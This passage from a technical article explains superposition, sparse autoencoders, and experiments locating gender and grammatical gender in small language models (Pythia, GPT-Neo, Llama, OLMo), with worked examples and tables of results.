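| A and B | raw reading | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| | after bias and ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

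The network makes errors when two features that aren't neighbours are active together. If A and C are active, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is below the threshold, so the network detects neither. B, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which is above the threshold, so the network detects it even though it is absent.

The directions of A and C add up to 0.62 times the direction of B, so "A and C" and "a moderate amount of B" produce the same two hidden values. No decoder can distinguish the two cases from those values. The most accurate choice is to decode them as B, because one rare feature is more likely than two at once.

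How rare the features must be is easy to work out in a simplified case. Suppose active features always have the value 1 and all five matter equally. Lengthening the pentagon's arrows to about 1.2 and setting the bias to about −0.45 makes a lone feature read 1 again (the trained networks also adjust lengths and biases to compensate for interference). If each arrangement makes the best constant guess for any feature it drops, the average squared errors are:

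| Chance that each feature is active | Two features kept | Two opposite pairs | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The best arrangement changes from two features to opposite pairs to the pentagon, in the same order as in the trained networks. The pairs and the pentagon are also best at the same sparsities as in those networks, though this match is partly luck, since the real experiment used features with unequal importance and varying values.

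Larger layers face the same trade-off. Elhage and colleagues use a theorem about recovering sparse lists to derive an upper limit on the number of features, which grows in proportion to the number of hidden values. If each feature is active with probability p, the limit per hidden value is proportional to 1/(p log(1/p)). Ignoring a constant factor, that is about 22 features when p is 1% and 145 when p is 0.1%. Many features of language are much rarer than this, such as those for a particular minor public figure.

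The number of hidden values a network needs also depends on how its later layers read the features. According to Shi and colleagues, if a single linear map has to recover every combination of k active features, that number grows almost as k². For a method that searches for the sparsest explanation, it is proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

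The hidden values in this toy model resemble the residual stream, where individual entries have no special status. Neurons in an MLP block are different because each has its own nonlinear function, which can encourage features to line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues tested this by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer and training the model on ten features with five neurons.

When features were active at least half the time, each neuron responded to a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons responded to several. When each feature was active 4% of the time or less, every feature had its own pair of neurons. The five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so each neuron responded to four features. Researchers call neurons that respond to several features polysemantic.

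Features that share a neuron will often be unrelated, because overlap does harm only when features are active together. In experiments, networks learned perpendicular directions for features that always occurred together if there was room, and neighbouring directions if there wasn't. Neighbouring directions are tolerable because, as the last rows of the pentagon table show, A and B come out correctly when both are active. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions. By this logic, a language model would do better to let willow trees overlap with income tax than with oaks, because willows and income tax are less likely to come up together.

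Networks can also compute with overlapping features. In another experiment, a network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When features were active 0.1% of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the network usefully approximated the absolute values. Computing seems to be more demanding than storage, however. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more neurons to compute the answers than to store them.

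The overlap affects weights as well. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, describes "weight superposition" as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model. So even a good list of directions in the activations wouldn't make the weights easy to interpret.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition, though. As the two-neuron code for gender and number showed, rotating the concepts' directions can mix the concepts in each neuron even when the directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions, which must overlap while still letting a decoder of a specified kind recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

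### Sparse autoencoders as a way back

If features are sparse and have directions, perhaps researchers can find the directions from the activations alone, which is what SAEs are for. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

Here x is an activation vector from the language model (the toy model's h), and c has one value for each dictionary entry. The dictionary usually has more entries than x has numbers.

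Each row of M is an entry, a direction of length 1. Multiplying M by x measures how far the activation points along each entry. The bias b sets a threshold, and the ReLU sets any value below it to zero. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its value in c.

The squared error in the loss pushes the active entries to reconstruct all of x. But a large dictionary can reconstruct the same vector in infinitely many ways, most of which use many entries at once. The second term therefore penalizes the total size of c, which favours reconstructions that use few entries, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The rows have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the rows longer and c smaller.

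An SAE with the five pentagon directions as its rows and a bias of −0.31 does the same calculation as the toy model's output, so it makes the same mistakes. One of these mistakes even gets a lower penalty than the correct code. When A and C are active, the correct code (A = 1, C = 1) and the false code (B = 0.62) both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 2α for the correct code and 0.62α for the false one.

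The penalty also makes coefficients too small, even when the SAE has found the right feature. If one feature has the value 1 and its entry points in the right direction, the loss for a coefficient c is (1 − c)² + αc, which is lowest at c = 1 − α/2 rather than at 1. Many later SAEs, called TopK SAEs, have no penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

A concept that is nearly always present is harder for an SAE to find, because the SAE relies on concepts being sparse. In the code for gender and number, every royal word has both a gender and a number. One dictionary could have entries for masculine, feminine, singular and plural. Two of them would be active for each word, for a penalty of (1 + 1)α = 2α. Another dictionary could have one entry for each of the four words, for a penalty of √2 α ≈ 1.41α. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty, and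 it has no entry for gender.

### Whether the dictionary is the right one

Since 2025, several groups have proved results about when an SAE will recover a network's features, assuming the network stores them as directions. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified SAE with no bias or penalty. They proved that the best solution is unique and recovers every feature exactly if two conditions hold: features are so rare that two are almost never active together, and no two directions have a positive overlap. The pentagon doesn't meet the second condition, so without a bias, A alone would also switch on B and E at 0.31.

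When features aren't that rare, the same kind of solution can make them shrink or vanish. In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two have opposite directions. The SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first, and the third is gone. Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight in the loss to the neurons that mix the most features.

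*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a broader recovery theorem that covers networks with more features than dimensions, even when the number of features is unknown. The theorem applies only if the number of features in any one example is limited. It identifies the smallest set of features that fits, which may not be the set the network uses.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, instead asked whether two SAEs trained separately on the same activations learn the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the entries. They proved that the codes can differ even if the dictionary is fixed. For some dictionaries, a second encoder rebuilds the activations just as accurately while switching on different entries. The pentagon's confusion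 between "A and C" and "B" is a small example.

They also proved that two SAEs must nearly agree under the following conditions:

- Both rebuild the activations with little error.
- The entries active in any two examples, taken together, are distinct enough. Technically, any combination of them must produce a vector of about the same length as its list of coefficients.
- Entries occur in varied combinations and with varied values, and no two always occur together.

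The disagreement approaches zero as the reconstruction error does. If only one pentagon feature is active at a time, two examples involve at most two directions, which can't cancel out, so the second condition holds. But if A and C are active in one example and B in another, the condition fails because A + C − 0.62B has length zero. The third condition matters because training doesn't push an SAE to separate concepts that always appear together. If eggs and the word "female" always appeared together in texts, with equal strength, one entry could represent both.

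SAEs trained on real language models often fall short of this agreement. When Nelson and colleagues trained standard TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, only about 40% of the entries active in either of two runs were active in both. Their changes to the method improved agreement greatly on artificial data and less consistently on real activations. The version that rebuilt Pythia's activations most accurately agreed slightly less across runs than the standard one, so agreement has to be checked separately from accuracy.

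Agreement between runs also doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. Every run might find the dictionary with one entry per royal word. A dictionary can also contain the right direction and still give wrong results, because the encoder may fail to switch the entry on at the right times. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes SAE entries that stay off when a known feature occurs, even though their directions appear to match it.

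### From toy models to language models

In the toy model, gradient descent gives each feature it keeps its own direction. This is evidence against part of tailcalled's argument, the claim that imprints have no reason to gather in one spot. Like gender in the two-neuron code, a feature can be spread over many neurons and still have a single direction.

The toy model has no bearing on the claim that language models contain only shadows of concepts, because Elhage and colleagues supplied its features as separate numbers and trained the network to copy them. A language model isn't given any features, and whether it forms a unified one for gender is in dispute. The recovery theorems also assume that the features exist.

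Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real models, but thought there was a good chance that the neat geometry was partly specific to their set-up. To support the first claim, they pointed out that real networks also have a mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer. That fits superposition, but rotated features would produce polysemantic neurons too. Finding a large dictionary doesn't show that a model uses superposition either, since researchers choose the number of entries before training the dictionary. Shi and colleagues warn that directions in a wide dictionary aren't necessarily the model's own features.

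Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing a concept they can specify in advance, such as gender. They can change a proposed gender direction and see whether "she" becomes "he", without first listing everything else the model represents.

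## Gender in small English models

If changing one direction in a small model's activations turns "she" into "he", the direction is clearly related to gender, but how much depends on what else it controls. A direction found with "Jane" and "John" may also work for new words, such as "Alice" or "sister". It may work on new tasks, such as choosing between "himself" and "herself" or guessing a person's occupation. It may also affect wider knowledge, such as which sex produces eggs, which is what tailcalled's anisogamy challenge is about. Researchers have tested new words and new tasks several times, but have hardly tested wider knowledge.

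### Reading gender with a probe

The usual way to look for a concept in activations is to train a linear probe. For an activation vector f, a gender probe computes

p(feminine) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·f + b))

Training adjusts the weights a and the constant b until the answers match the labels. Because a has one weight for each entry of f, it is also a direction that researchers can later use for an intervention.

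A probe may be accurate because of its own training rather than because of the model. With a residual stream of 512 entries, like Pythia-70M's, a probe can fit almost any set of a few hundred labels. Testing it on new sentences helps, but less so if they repeat the same names, because the probe could have memorised that "Jane" belongs in one group and "John" in the other.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe is memorising its labels. They gave each word an arbitrary label, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained a second probe to predict those labels. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent them, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on gender and 95% on the control is weaker evidence that the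 model represents gender than one that scores 93% and 55%.

Even a selective probe may detect information that the model doesn't use, like the value of the toy network's unconnected third neuron. Testing this requires changing the activation along the probe's direction. If the model doesn't use the information, the change would have little effect on the pronoun.

### Swapping gender between two sentences

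Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tried it on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each of their 29 tasks consists of paired sentences that call for different next words. They adapted 28 tasks from SyntaxGym, an existing collection of grammar tests, and added one for gender, with pairs such as "John walked because" (he) and "Jane walked because" (she).

For each pair, they ran the model on one sentence, the base b, and changed its activation at one position and layer using the other sentence, the source s. If a is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

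f* = f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a

This replaces the base's value along the direction a with the source's value and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. In the earlier toy network, the gender direction was (0.6, 0.8). Take "queen", with activations (−0.2, 1.4), as the base and "kings", with activations (0.2, −1.4), as the source. Their values along the direction are 1 and −1, so the new activation is (−0.2, 1.4) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.4, −0.2). This is the activation for "king", so the swap changed the gender and kept the number singular.

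To score a swap, they calculated how far it moved the odds from the base's correct word, y_b, to the source's, y_s:

log odds-ratio = log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p*(y_s | b, s) / p*(y_b | b, s) ]

Here p is the original model and p* is the model with the swap. If the original model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.05 after "Jane walked because", the odds are 18 to 1 for "she". If the swap changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, the odds become 3 to 1 for "he", and the score is log(18 × 3), or about 4. A swap that does nothing scores 0.

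They compared several ways of choosing the direction a. One uses the direction found by a probe, and another uses the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a random direction, performs the swap on the training pairs, and uses gradient descent to adjust the direction until the model gives the source's word. The model's weights stay fixed. DAS is the only one of these methods that uses the model's output during training, which is a considerable advantage when the methods are compared on how well they change that output.

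For each task they sampled 200 training pairs and used each pair both ways, for 400 examples. They made 100 test examples from 50 other pairs in the same way. They found a separate direction for every layer and position, kept the highest-scoring position in each layer, and averaged the scores over layers. They expected to find something at every layer because information about the name must be somewhere in the residual stream to affect the final prediction.

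They also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. In the control for gender, the direction has to make the model output "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". Unlike in the original version, the names still fall into the same two groups, so the control tests whether a method can connect those groups to unrelated words. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control.

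These are the results for Pythia-70M:

| Direction | Score, all tasks | Selectivity, all tasks | Score, gender task | Selectivity, gender task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 7.60 | 2.87 | 3.29 | 1.68 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 2.86 | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| Difference of averages | 2.12 | 2.15 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
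| Whole activation replaced | 2.81 | 2.77 | 2.99 | 3.03 |

If the logarithms are natural, a score of 7.60 means the typical swap multiplies the odds by about 2,000. The probe multiplies them by 15 and a random direction by 1.03. The contrast with random directions matters most for the question of location. In a space of 512 dimensions, almost any single direction has little effect on the odds, and a few have a large one.

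The DAS figure overstates the case, though. Its average is far higher than the score for replacing the whole activation with the source's, even though that replacement copies everything the model had computed at that position. One direction can score higher than the full replacement if parts of the activation have opposing effects. For example, if one part of the difference between two sentences adds 5 to the score and another subtracts 2, the full replacement scores 3, but a direction containing only the first part scores 5. DAS searches for such directions, whether or not the model uses them on their own. It also did well on the meaningless control, so its lead over the probe in selectivity is only 0.01. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the probe was ahead by 3.79 to 2.48. Arora and colleagues also got effects from DAS on an untrained model, which confirmed earlier findings.

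(The probe's selectivity is slightly higher than its score. This can happen when a gender swap shifts "dog" and "give" in the wrong direction, which makes the control score negative.)

Swapping along the probe's one direction scored 2.95, and replacing all 512 numbers scored 2.99, so in this task one direction per layer and position had nearly the same effect as the whole activation. The two scores were further apart in most of the other models. In models with at least 31 million parameters, the probe's score was between 63% and 99% of the complete swap's, with no steady trend with model size. The 14-million-parameter model chose the right pronoun only 58% of the time, so there was little mechanism to find.

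A direction can separate two groups well but work poorly for interventions. Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method for separating groups, uses the labels, as the probe does, yet intervening along its gender direction worked barely better than using a random one. A likely reason is that the method favours directions along which each group varies very little. Suppose the two genders are 2 units apart along one direction, with a spread of 1 within each group, and 0.02 apart along another, with a spread of 0.001. The method will choose the second direction because it separates the groups far more cleanly. But a swap along that direction moves the activation by only 0.02, which may be too small to affect later layers.

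Arora and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same task, so none of these results show transfer between tasks. Even transfer to new words was only partly tested, because the test sentences were new but came from the same templates, and names from the training pairs may have appeared in them again. SyntaxGym also has tests with "himself" and "herself", which would have been a natural next test for a direction found on "he" and "she". But Arora and colleagues merged these into tasks about number, such as choosing between "himself" and "themselves".

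### From pronouns to occupations

Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, compared gender directions across tasks by a different route. They calculated the directions from the model's weights, with almost no data. Their method starts from the output they want to explain, such as the score for "she" minus the score for "he", and works backwards. If a layer computes Wx from its input x, and the vector n picks out the difference between the two scores, then

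n·(Wx) = (Wᵀn)·x

Wᵀn is the direction in the input that determines the difference. Repeating the step gives a direction for each earlier layer. Attention heads and MLP blocks aren't simple matrices, so the method needs two approximations. It treats how much a head attends to each token as fixed, and it replaces each MLP block with its best linear approximation around one chosen input. The result shows what a head would pass on about gender if it attended to the name, but not whether it does.

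Dunefsky and Cohan used GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads each, and began with two closely related choices, "she" or "he" and "her" or "him". In four heads, the directions for the two choices had cosine similarities between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Three of these heads also had large effects on the pronoun when the researchers replaced their activations with those from a sentence about the other gender. The fourth, in layer 18, had one of the strongest gender directions by its weights but little effect in this test. They suggest that it may not attend to the right tokens.

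The similarity also held on ordinary text. Across about a million tokens, in the three heads that mattered, a token's value along one direction accounted for 82% to 96% of the variation in its value along the other.

The researchers then studied occupations. After "My friend Jane is an excellent", a model that hasn't been further trained to behave well is more likely to produce "nurse" than after the same words about John. They added up the scores for "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary", subtracted those for "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor", and worked backwards from the result to find a direction at the name. It was almost the same as the direction for "she" and "he", with a cosine similarity of 0.966 for one route through the model and 0.977 for another. Two random directions in the 2,048-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Removing the pronoun direction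 would leave only about a quarter of the length of the occupation direction (√(1 − 0.966²) ≈ 0.26).

However, the similarity of 0.966 may be partly due to the method, because both calculations go back through the same two attention heads, and a matrix can make unrelated directions similar. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but a matrix that multiplies the first entry by 10 and leaves the second alone turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a similarity of 0.98. Repeating the calculation for a pair of choices unrelated to gender would help show how much of the 0.966 is due to gender.

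There is other evidence that gender is involved. On 600 artificial prompts with gendered names, the value along the occupation direction accounted for 88% of the variation in the model's preference for one set of jobs over the other. In ordinary text, the tokens with the highest values were mostly feminine names, such as "Rita" and "Catherine", and endings such as "ine", as in "Josephine". The lowest included "husband", "brother" and "his". The method used no information about how the occupations differed by gender, so this is good evidence that the model uses gender to link the name to the stereotype. This result is probably the best case for transfer to a new task in a model of this size.

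The same experiments suggest that gender is easier to capture with a single direction than other concepts are. One direction accounted for about 94.5% of the variation in the choice between "she" and "he", but 43% of the variation in the choice between "Democrat" and "Republican" after a politician's name. A probe trained on 60 examples did as well for pronouns but worse for politicians, at 30%. Generalising from gender would therefore overestimate how well single directions capture concepts as a whole.

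Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, tried a harder test of new words by checking whether gender directions carried over to French. His results, which he posted informally, showed no clear trends, but he was surprised that the directions carried over as well in small models as in larger ones. One direction was the difference between the output vectors for "she" and "he", and it worked slightly better in the smaller models. The difference between average activations did about as well as a method that needs much more computation to search for the best direction to erase.

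Roger also noticed that in larger models the effective direction can change radically from one range of layers to another. Such a model has several gender directions in succession, so using an early one at a late layer may have no effect. He wanted larger benchmarks before drawing conclusions, and without them his results only justify further study.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

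Dunefsky and Cohan compared directions, while the SHIFT experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) removed them. SHIFT, short for sparse human-interpretable feature trimming, starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The researchers ran short professional biographies through Pythia-70M and trained a linear classifier on the activations to tell professors from nurses. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do equally well by learning gender. They then tested it on a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses.

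SHIFT is meant to repair the classifier without balanced data. Researchers first estimate how much each entry in a set of SAE dictionaries affects the classifier's answer. A person then looks at texts that activate the most influential entries and decides which of those entries are about gender. The researchers set those to zero and can also retrain the classifier on what is left.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M and varied where the removal took place:

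| Where the gender features were removed | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 only | 84% |
| Layers 3–4 only | 81% |
| Layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79% |
| Layer 4, residual stream only, with a TopK SAE | 90% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the original classifier had learned little about professions that it could use when gender was no longer a useful cue. With the gender features removed, its accuracy was almost 90%. The activations had already contained the information about professions, and removing gender left most of it intact, so the two concepts must be fairly separate in these dictionaries.

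The rows also show why removing gender at one point doesn't prove it was stored there. Removing it at the embedding works nearly as well as removing it everywhere, because gender enters the model through words such as "she" and "Mary". Removing it from the residual stream after layer 4 also works, because everything the classifier reads passes through that point. Gender was available at both points and at those in between. The first version of the experiment needed 16 dictionaries, but a single better dictionary in the right place had a slightly larger effect.

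Marks and colleagues wanted to run SHIFT on neurons for comparison, but people couldn't tell from a neuron's activations what it represented. For one neuron shown in the paper, they couldn't say whether it contributes to gender or to profession, whereas some of the SAE features simply respond to "he" or to female names. Marks and colleagues therefore used the balanced data to choose which neurons to ablate, which gave the neurons an unfair advantage.

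There were several gender features, not just one. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which used the same classifier to test more specialised SAEs, tried removing between 1 and 200 of the features with the greatest effect on gender to find the best number. The dictionaries come from general text, which is a point in their favour, but the researchers chose entries by their effect on this classifier rather than taking a direction found on pronouns and using it unchanged. They also attached the classifier to the model themselves, so its repair shows that gender and profession are separable in Pythia-70M's activations, but not that the model relies on the same features when it predicts words.

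Later versions have addressed part of this. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a version in which a probe for gender replaces the person. The program ranks features by how much they contribute to the probe, removes the top ones, and measures the effect on profession. This is closer to transfer, since it selects features on one task and tests them on another. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the work on the biographies to Gemma-2-9B, a model more than a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M.

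### The Pythia-70M feature in the thread

The commenter who cited a gender feature in Pythia-70M when arguing against tailcalled wrote in 2024 that "we" had checked it the year before. The timing fits the 2023 paper on SAEs by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, but its main text reports no gender experiment. The thread also gives no figures and doesn't specify which layer the feature was in, how far the pronouns shifted, or whether other words shifted too.

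The commenter's claim is still believable, and experiments support most of it. CausalGym found a direction in the same model that shifts its predictions of "he" and "she" about as much as a complete swap does. SHIFT found dictionary entries that respond to "he" and to female names and influence a classifier. These experiments don't show that one dictionary entry is enough. CausalGym's number is the better one to cite for the claim, but it comes from a probe rather than an SAE.

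### What is left when gender is gone

Whether removing gender leaves a model undecided between "he" and "she" depends on how the model encodes gender. In the toy network, masculine was −1 and feminine was 1, so setting the value to zero put a word in the middle. A model could equally use 0 for masculine and 1 for feminine. It would still have a single gender direction, and swaps would still work both ways, but ablation would make the model treat everyone as male.

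*Micro-experiment*, an informal forum post about Google's Gemma-2-2B, found signs of the second arrangement. Its author gave the model "John was a young" and "Mary was a young" and traced which features contributed to the next word. Among the features that contributed substantially, those related to gender supplied 73.8% of the activation behind "woman" but only 28.8% of the activation behind "man". The author then turned groups of features down. A slight push against the female features was enough to change "woman" to "man". A push five or ten times as strong against the male features never produced a female noun. (Turning the male features up made John "a young, energetic cat".)

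The author interprets this to mean that maleness is the default in this model and that female features override it. This is a hypothesis, because it rests on only two prompts and a measure that the author wasn't sure about. If it is true, it matters for every ablation experiment in this section. If the thread's feature marked only femininity, removing it would make "she" less likely after "Mary" and have no effect after "John". Someone who tested only sentences about men would conclude that the feature had nothing to do with gender.

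### Heads, neurons and circuits

A direction usually runs across many neurons, so these results don't show whether gender is also concentrated in particular components. Older work on gender bias mostly found that it was. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced causal mediation analysis to this problem in 2020. They gave GPT-2 a prompt such as "The nurse said that", set one neuron or attention head to the activation it has when the sentence is about a man, and measured the change in the odds of "he" and "she". The effects came mainly from a small part of the network, although some components strengthened each other and others cancelled out.

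In 2021, De Cao and colleagues found something similar in an LSTM, an older type of network, by searching for the smallest set of neurons that would change its prediction. In 2023, Chintam and colleagues applied three such methods to GPT-2 small and found considerable overlap in the components they identified. Retraining only those components reduced gender bias and damaged the model less than retraining all of it. However, the results were sensitive to the choice of dataset, so they may not transfer to other data.

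A small set of neurons can be enough to change a pronoun even if other neurons also carry gender and the set has other functions. Veloso and Schütze (2026) asked in *GKnow* whether the parts of a model that handle one gender task also handle others. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, which are small by current standards, though far larger than Pythia-70M. Their prompts vary in both the clue and the kind of answer. The clue can be factual, as when "the sister" calls for "she", or stereotypical, as when "the nurse" does. The answer can be a pronoun or a word such as "female".

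For each type of prompt, they looked for a circuit, a set of connections between heads and MLP blocks that reproduces most of the model's behaviour. They scored every connection by its estimated effect and kept the smallest set that recovered at least 80% of the behaviour. Then they tested each circuit on the other types of prompt. The table shows the share of Llama's behaviour that each circuit recovered.

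| Prompts | Circuit from "woman" → "she" | Circuit from "nurse" → "she" | Circuit from "sister" → "female" | Circuit from "nurse" → "female" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" → "she" | 91% | 93% | 92% | 77% |
| "nurse" → "she" | 55% | 89% | 82% | 78% |
| "sister" → "female" | 28% | 46% | 81% | 83% |
| "nurse" → "female" | 24% | 37% | 71% | 80% |

Facts about gender are hard to separate from stereotypes here. The circuit for linking "nurse" to "she" performs just as well at linking "woman" to "she" as the circuit found for that task. This agrees with Dunefsky and Cohan's finding that pronouns and stereotyped occupations share a direction in a much smaller model.

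Circuits found on "female" recover most of the behaviour on pronouns, but a circuit found on "woman" and "she" recovers only about a quarter of the behaviour on words like "female". This may simply be because the circuits for pronouns are smaller. Of all the connections in either the "woman" to "she" circuit or the "nurse" to "female" circuit, only 7% are in both. But the figure would also be 7% if the first circuit were contained in a second one 14 times its size. In that case, Llama would use a small common core for gender and add many more connections to produce the word "female". The overlap figures alone don't show whether the circuits are nested this way or have little in common.

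Veloso and Schütze also ablated individual neurons. Liu and colleagues (2024) and Yu and Ananiadou (2025) had identified neurons behind biased predictions and tested whether switching them off would reduce the bias. Of the more than 400,000 neurons in Llama's MLP blocks, Veloso and Schütze set to zero the 50 that contributed most to predicting gender from stereotypes. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, which would look like a success on a benchmark that tests only for bias.

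But the probability of the correct answer on factual prompts fell too, from 91% to 80%. Llama answered every factual prompt correctly before the ablation and about 90% of them after it. In OLMo, the same ablation lowered the stereotyped answers from 64% to 56% and the factual ones from 90% to 83%. These neurons seem to be involved in gender generally, or at least in words for it, and aren't specific to bias. The model uses them both for stereotypes about words like "nurse" and for the actual gender of words like "sister".

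On the stereotyped prompts, the probability Llama lost went mainly to neutral answers such as "they" and "person", which rose from 3% to 29%. "He" didn't gain at the expense of "she", although one would expect it to if these neurons encoded only femininity. The main results compare the ablated models only with the intact ones. Ablating 50 equally active neurons chosen at random as a comparison would show how much of the damage is specific to gender.

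Gender is located in particular neurons to some extent. Removing about one neuron in 10,000 has a clear effect, which is hard to explain if gender is spread evenly over the network. A few of the neurons are easy for people to recognise. One in OLMo's last layer raises or lowers the scores of "she", "her" and "woman" relative to words like "handsome" and "Brothers", and it helps with choosing both pronouns and gendered nouns. A neuron in Llama that separates out men's names such as "Mark" and "Phil" was found only in tasks where the answer is a name. Yet with 50 neurons removed, Llama still answered nine in ten factual prompts correctly, so most of what it needs for gender must be elsewhere or exist in several copies.

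### Towards eggs and sperm

One part of the same study comes a little closer to testing wider knowledge. Veloso and Schütze tried the ablation on DiFair, a set of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit in which people had marked the clues to gender. These include pronouns and names, but also historical and biological references. For the 49 sentences with such clues, they measured the gap between the probabilities of the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine one. Ablating 50 neurons shrank the gap from 46 percentage points to 15 in Llama, and from 48 to 27 in OLMo.

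These neurons were found using simple prompts about nurses and other stereotypes, but changing them also affected the models' answers on sentences that people had written for other purposes. This is a fairly demanding kind of transfer. It doesn't meet the anisogamy challenge, because the sentences mix biological clues with other kinds and the answer is always a gendered word, so the models may only have become worse at producing gendered words.

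## Grammar across constructions and languages

English grammar rarely depends on gender outside pronouns. In Spanish, French and German, every noun has a gender, and articles and adjectives change form to match it. A model of these languages has to use gender in many constructions, just as a model of English has to use number ("this dog barks", "these dogs bark"). It could use the same components for all of these constructions or separate components for each.

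### Grammatical gender

Agreement is the matching of one word's form to another's. In French, "the dress is blue" is "la robe est bleue" because "robe" is feminine, while "the bag is blue" is "le sac est bleu" because "sac" is masculine. The meanings of nouns like these are little help in guessing their gender. The word for bridge, for example, is masculine in Spanish ("puente") and feminine in German ("Brücke"). A model therefore has to learn the gender of each such noun separately, although it could then apply one rule to choose the article and the adjective.

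The grammatical gender of a noun for a person usually matches the person's gender. Spanish has "programador" for a male programmer and "programadora" for a female one, but "puente" ("bridge") has no feminine version. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, therefore swapped the gender of animate nouns only. Their results on gender don't cover nouns like "bridge" and "table", whose grammatical gender doesn't reflect a person's gender.

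Studies of grammar report three kinds of sharing. Two tasks share a *unit* if the same neuron, or the same entry of the residual stream, matters in both. They share a *direction* if the same weighted combination of units carries the information in both. They share a *causal role* if the same change to the model has matching effects on both. In the toy network, gender and number share both neurons, but their directions are perpendicular. Two languages could also share a direction but not a causal role, for example if the direction carries number in both French and German sentences but later layers use it only in French.

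### A few directions for gender and number

Amini and colleagues took Spanish sentences from two collections of real text and wrote a program that changes the gender or number of one noun, along with every word that agrees with it. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". A native speaker checked 100 of the new sentences and accepted 73.

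They compared the model's activations at the noun before and after each swap, and looked for the direction that accounted for the most change. In multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in blanks in a text, one direction accounted for nearly 20% of the change, both for gender and for number. In a Spanish GPT-2, one or two directions accounted for more than half. If the change were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, each direction would account for about 0.13%.

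Even so, 80% of the change in BERT and RoBERTa lies outside the main direction. Much of that remainder seems to matter little for the choice of words. In RoBERTa, Amini and colleagues blanked out the article, the adjective or the noun and measured how far a swap shifted the predicted probabilities. Adding the average difference between masculine and feminine to the original activation removed 86% of the gap for articles and about 60% for adjectives and nouns. For number, the same method removed between 56% and 70%.

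The direction varies somewhat with the kind of word. In BERT, the average gender difference at nouns has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the one at adjectives, but only 0.58 with the one at determiners (words such as "el" and "la"). The figures for grammatical number are almost identical. A similarity of 0.58 is far above chance in so many dimensions, but the noun direction would capture only about a third of the squared difference at determiners (0.58² ≈ 0.34).

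The swapped sentences also show a weakness of probes. On ordinary text, a probe predicted the noun's gender from a representation of the whole sentence with over 90% accuracy. When the data included both versions of every sentence, accuracy fell to around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Presumably the probe had relied on the sentence's topic. A sentence about giving birth nearly always has a feminine subject, but the swapped data also contain "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés" (the man gave birth to six babies). Errors in the swapped sentences may account for some of the drop.

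### Where number sits in a sentence

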